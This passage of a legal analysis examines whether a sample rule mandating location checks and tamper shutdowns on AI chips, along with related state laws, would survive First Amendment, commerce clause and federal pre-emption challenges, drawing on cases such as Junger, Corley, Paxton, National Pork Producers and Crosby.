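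In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Federal export rules let him send the same code abroad in a printed book but required a licence for the electronic version. The court added that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does, and sent the case back to the trial judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the successors to those export rules, so it cannot assume that a limit on publishing code is exempt from the First Amendment.

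In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order requiring Eric Corley's hacker magazine to remove a program it had posted for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The DMCA forbade posting such programs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Under this test, a law survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

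The sample rule would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Keeping AI chips from foreign armies is an important interest, and the rule would not stop anyone from publishing anything. A chip that shuts down after tampering does so regardless of the program it is running. A rule that made chips refuse to train certain models would be more vulnerable, as would the printer bills, because the chip or printer would have to examine what the user had written or designed and block some of it. The states could answer, as in *Corley*, that they object to the gun and not to the information in the file.

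### Compelled messages and age checks

A mandate can also force a company to convey a message. In October 2026 the trade group NetChoice asked a federal court to block California's AB 56, which requires mental health warnings on social media. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, the group argues that the state may not make services "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. The argument has some force against a warning whose scientific basis people dispute. It is much weaker against a location check, in which a chip sends a signed reply to a server and no person reads an opinion. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let governments require purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial advertising if they are not unduly burdensome. A technical signal isn't advertising, but judges may well be at least as lenient with it.

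California's age signal is harder to classify, because it is factual but may affect what people can read. Tsukayama (2026) argues in *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* that lawmakers need not sacrifice First Amendment rights and privacy to make the internet safer. The state's best precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that a state may keep such material from children and so may require proof of age, even though this burdens adults. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

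*Paxton* does not settle the matter for California's law, which covers all apps, including news and weather apps. In December 2025 a federal trial judge blocked Texas's app store law, comparing it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door, and Texas appealed. California's law is milder because it does not require identity documents or a parent's consent for each download. No court seems to have ruled on it yet.

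The First Amendment binds Congress and federal agencies as well as the states, so a chip maker could raise these arguments against either version of the sample rule. The Fourth Amendment objection to location tracking also applies to both versions.

### One state's rule and the national market

Courts have long inferred from the commerce clause that states may not obstruct trade with one another, even when Congress has not legislated. If a state adopted the sample rule, a chip maker could challenge it under this doctrine. Makers design one chip for the whole country, so a rule for chips sold in California would in practice change chips sold in Ohio.

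The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The farmers argued that a state may not in effect control how people do business outside its borders. All nine justices agreed that such effects alone do not make a law invalid. The Court explained that the doctrine they relied on exists mainly to stop states from favouring their own businesses over out-of-state competitors, which the farmers had not accused California of doing.

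The farmers' second argument was that the burden on trade clearly exceeded the local benefits. It failed by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Some justices thought judges could not weigh profits against animal welfare, while others thought the farmers had not shown a substantial burden. A chip maker might have a stronger argument if two states required incompatible location systems, because no single chip could then satisfy both. One state acting alone would have a good chance of winning, especially California, which would be hard to accuse of protecting local firms from outsiders because several leading chip designers are based there.

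The doctrine protects Congress's own power, so this objection does not apply to a federal mandate from Congress or from an agency acting under a valid statute.

### When federal law overrides a state

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a doctrine called pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, or a court can find that a state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

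Pre-emption threatens a state version of the sample rule more than the commerce clause does. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that discouraged state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, because the law interfered with the flexible control over Burma sanctions that Congress had given the President. Congress has likewise given the President control over exports of advanced chips. If California required location checks to keep chips out of China, a court could find that the state was running its own export policy. A rule that California justified by thefts from local data centres would be safer, if judges believed the justification.

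The California age law faces a narrower preemption problem. The federal law on children's online privacy bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with it. The Ninth Circuit has held that this does not block state laws that forbid the same conduct as the federal law, but California's law also requires a signal that the federal law doesn't mention. The state can argue that an additional duty is not inconsistent with the federal law.

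A federal agency can pre-empt state law only where it has authority of its own. When the FCC gave up most of its regulation of broadband in 2018, it also tried to stop the states from regulating in its place. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit struck down that blanket ban because the agency could not identify a statute that authorised it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The FCC would first have to show that it has authority over AI models, which would be as hard as showing that it has authority over AI chips.
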